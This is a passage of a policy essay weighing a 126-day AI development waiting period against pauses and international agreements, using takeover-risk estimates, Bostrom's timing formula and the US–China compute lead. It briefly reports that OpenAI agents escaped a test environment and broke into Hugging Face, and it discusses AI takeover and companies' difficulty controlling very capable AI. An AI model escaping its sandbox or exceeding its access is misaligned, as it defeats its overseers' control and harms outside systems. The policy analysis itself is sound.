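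Dean and Larsen expect a compute cap to gain about a year, but they think even that would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put a more durable policy in place, such as an international agreement. If they are right, much of the value of a four-month delay depends on whether governments can reach an agreement in that time, which would be quick for arms control.

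Very few people have published estimates of how the risk changes with the time available. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) comes closest. It describes five scenarios that differ in how much political will there is to make AI safe.

| Scenario | Time for safety work | Estimated risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 7% |
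| Plan B: the US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Between A and E |
| Plan C: the leading company uses its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Between A and E |
| Plan D: a small team with little support inside the company | Very little | Between A and E |
| Plan E: almost nobody makes an effort | None | 75% |

A delay of 126 days falls within the range for Plan C. But the scenarios differ in effort as well as time, so the drop from 75% to 7% doesn't show what ten years would achieve without that effort. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead to work on safety, whereas a company under a waiting period could spend the four months trying to make its next model more capable.

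To see what partial progress might be worth, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% and falls steadily with extra time. If each extra year halves the risk, a 126-day delay lowers it to about 31%. If halving it takes five years, the same delay lowers it to about 38%. Even the slower case cuts the risk by about two percentage points, which is a lot when the outcome is human extinction. The reduction would be close to zero if safety depended on a theoretical breakthrough still decades away. The claim that four months do little is therefore most convincing to people who think alignment is extremely hard, or who think the risk is already tiny.

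### Why later months may be worth more

Lifland's median estimates are that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay SAR by about 2 months and TED-AI by about 3.5 to 5 months, which would lengthen the period between them by roughly 1.5 to 3 months. AI can match the best human researchers throughout that period, so it could do a great deal of safety research.

A month of such help could be worth several months of today's work. The delays calculated for a 14-day wait imply that AI speeds up research about 4.6-fold by the time SAR arrives. If safety research sped up as much, 1.5 to 3 extra months would be worth about 7 to 14 months of unaided work. The upper end of that estimate is within Amodei's range. This estimate is probably optimistic, because AI may help less where results are hard to check, and it is often hard to check whether a safety method will still work on a much stronger model.

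Safety researchers would also have better tools than capabilities researchers, because Amodei's rule lets them use the newest model from the first day. If the speed-up would double every 30 days without the rule, the newest model would be about twice as helpful as the one capabilities researchers had to use during a 60-day wait. Safety research could then progress faster relative to capabilities research, as well as having more time.

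The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also thinks that late delays are the most valuable. He expects safety to improve very quickly in the first weeks or months after AI reaches human level, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. Progress would stay fast for perhaps another year, then slow as the easier problems ran out. He therefore recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then being ready to pause, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A waiting period fits this advice fairly well, since most of its effect comes late, but it slows research at every stage, while his ideal pause comes between building the system and deploying it fully.

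Late months of delay also have a drawback, because a longer gap between SAR and TED-AI leaves very capable AI for longer in companies that may not be able to control it or protect it from theft. Bostrom expects the world to become more dangerous around that time, for instance because AI may help more people make bioweapons, and considers this a reason to keep pauses short.

The value of a delay depends on how companies use the time. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company without a cap, only 4% of computing power goes to research that doesn't improve capabilities. If total computing power stayed constant, 126 more days at 4% would give that research as much additional computing as raising its share to 5.4% for one year. Some work needs calendar time, such as watching how a model behaves over several months. But a government that wanted more safety experiments could get them more directly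 by requiring companies to run them.

### Lives and benefits lost to delay

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If superintelligence would end most deaths from disease and ageing, each day of delay would mean a great many deaths that it could have prevented. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, or 21 million in 126 days.

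Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people now have an average of 40 years left to live, so he gives each person a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. A successful superintelligence lowers this to 1 in 1,400, about the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. The launch may also kill everyone, with a probability that falls over time as safety work advances. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

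*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk if the launch happens now, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is not to wait at all. The table applies the formula to a few illustrative cases.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
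|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

When safety work is very fast, a long delay is unnecessary because the risk soon becomes small. The best delay is longest when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. In every case where waiting helps, the best delay is longer than 126 days.

In the model, each person has a 0.86% chance of dying during a 126-day delay, before superintelligence arrives. The delay is worth it only if safety work lowers the risk at launch enough to compensate. If that risk is 20%, it has to fall to about 19.3%. If it is 40%, a cut of half a percentage point is enough, and the delay achieves this as long as extra time would halve the risk within about 19 years.

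Even this overstates the harm of a short delay, because Bostrom's death rate is an average over people's remaining lives, and far fewer than 1 in 40 people die each year. The 21 million deaths in 126 days are about 0.26% of the world's population. On that figure, if the risk is 20%, lowering it by about 0.2 percentage points would compensate for the delay.

Other assumptions change the answer in both directions. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving their interests extra weight makes the best delay shorter. Bostrom finds that valuing distant years less than near ones usually makes it longer, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life today. The largest omission is future generations, because Bostrom counts only people alive now and leaves the rest for later work. Extinction would also prevent future generations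 from existing, so people who care about those generations should accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk.

### The lead over China

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the American lead over China in computing power, about 9 to 1, is more important than the lead in months discussed in earlier sections, which makes a four-month delay look dangerous. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which should make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally good.

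A waiting period doesn't take away chips, so most of this advantage would survive. If a 60-day wait slowed an American company's research by 22%, as in the rough calculation for the takeoff model, the company would still do research about 1.5 times as fast as its Chinese rival. Late in a fast takeoff, the same wait could halve the American company's research speed, leaving the two about even.

Parrack discusses what would happen if China pooled its computing power and the United States couldn't, which looks like a serious problem for the argument. If three Chinese companies of equal size combined their chips, the American company's advantage in computing power would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and its advantage in research speed would fall below 10%. Even a modest slowdown from the wait would then make its research slower than the Chinese companies'. The American companies might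 have to pool their own chips too, which would probably require the government's help. Parrack also considers the possibility that export controls on chips fail.

Even if the two countries' AI ended up equally good, the United States could run much more of it. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, and each spends half a unit on research. The United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI workers in its economy and military, 17 times as much as China's remaining half unit.

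Parrack also suggests that slower development might delay the United States little or not at all, because accidents cause delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. This supports a waiting period less than it supports slowing down in general, because companies would still test their new models during the wait, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment. A better argument is that more time lets companies improve their security. A lead in AI is worth little if another country can steal the model, and Parrack thinks the companies are not on track to protect themselves against a determined government.

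Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to afford reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

### Pausing instead

If safety takes many years, neither a waiting period nor the American lead provides enough time. Lifland and his colleagues would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, which would gain some time and show China that the United States was serious. They would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the Chinese government seemed determined to race anyway, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing and look for ways to slow China.

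A pause by the United States alone would not last long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year. If the United States and China agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it might last a couple of years before another country caught up.

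Scher and his colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore want the United States and China to lead a worldwide agreement that could last for decades. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise people could build more dangerous models without exceeding the limits. People could still use existing AI.

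Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would require countries to give up useful AI and the United States to give up its lead. Inspections might expose secrets, investors would lose money, and governments could abuse some of the new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. They think the agreement would work technically if countries adopted it immediately, but that better algorithms could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist.

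Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, without waiting for an agreement or for its competitors to stop. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's latest offer to slowing down to 85. Jurkovic thinks that in a substantial share of scenarios the leading company fails to solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, and that these scenarios call for a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. He suggests persuading the companies directly or lobbying California. He would focus on the federal government only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

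Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build it safely.

Amodei's concern about authoritarian states is a good reason not to stop alone for long, but a much weaker reason to reject an agreement that binds China and that inspectors can verify. Like Lifland, he favours seeking coordination with China, so the two differ mainly on whether American companies should keep improving their models while the governments talk. Any delay would also postpone the benefits of AI, but on Bostrom's figures a fairly small gain in safety would make up for a few months without them. The remaining argument against delay is that companies can build superintelligence safely. Mowshowitz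 complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

A different objection is that AI development might not recover from a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on huge investment and that investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long period with little funding when progress would depend mostly on chips slowly getting better. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. He shares Forethought's worry about explosive progress once a pause ends, and adds that a national security exemption could move the work into secret military projects.

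These dangers are much smaller under a waiting period, because companies can keep selling their models, attracting investment and doing research. For the same reason, a waiting period gains much less time than a successful international agreement would. People who want such an agreement can still support the waiting period, as Lifland does. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could start with domestic rules and then try to extend them to other countries, which would be easier to persuade if American inspectors had already shown they could find out what a company's chips were doing.
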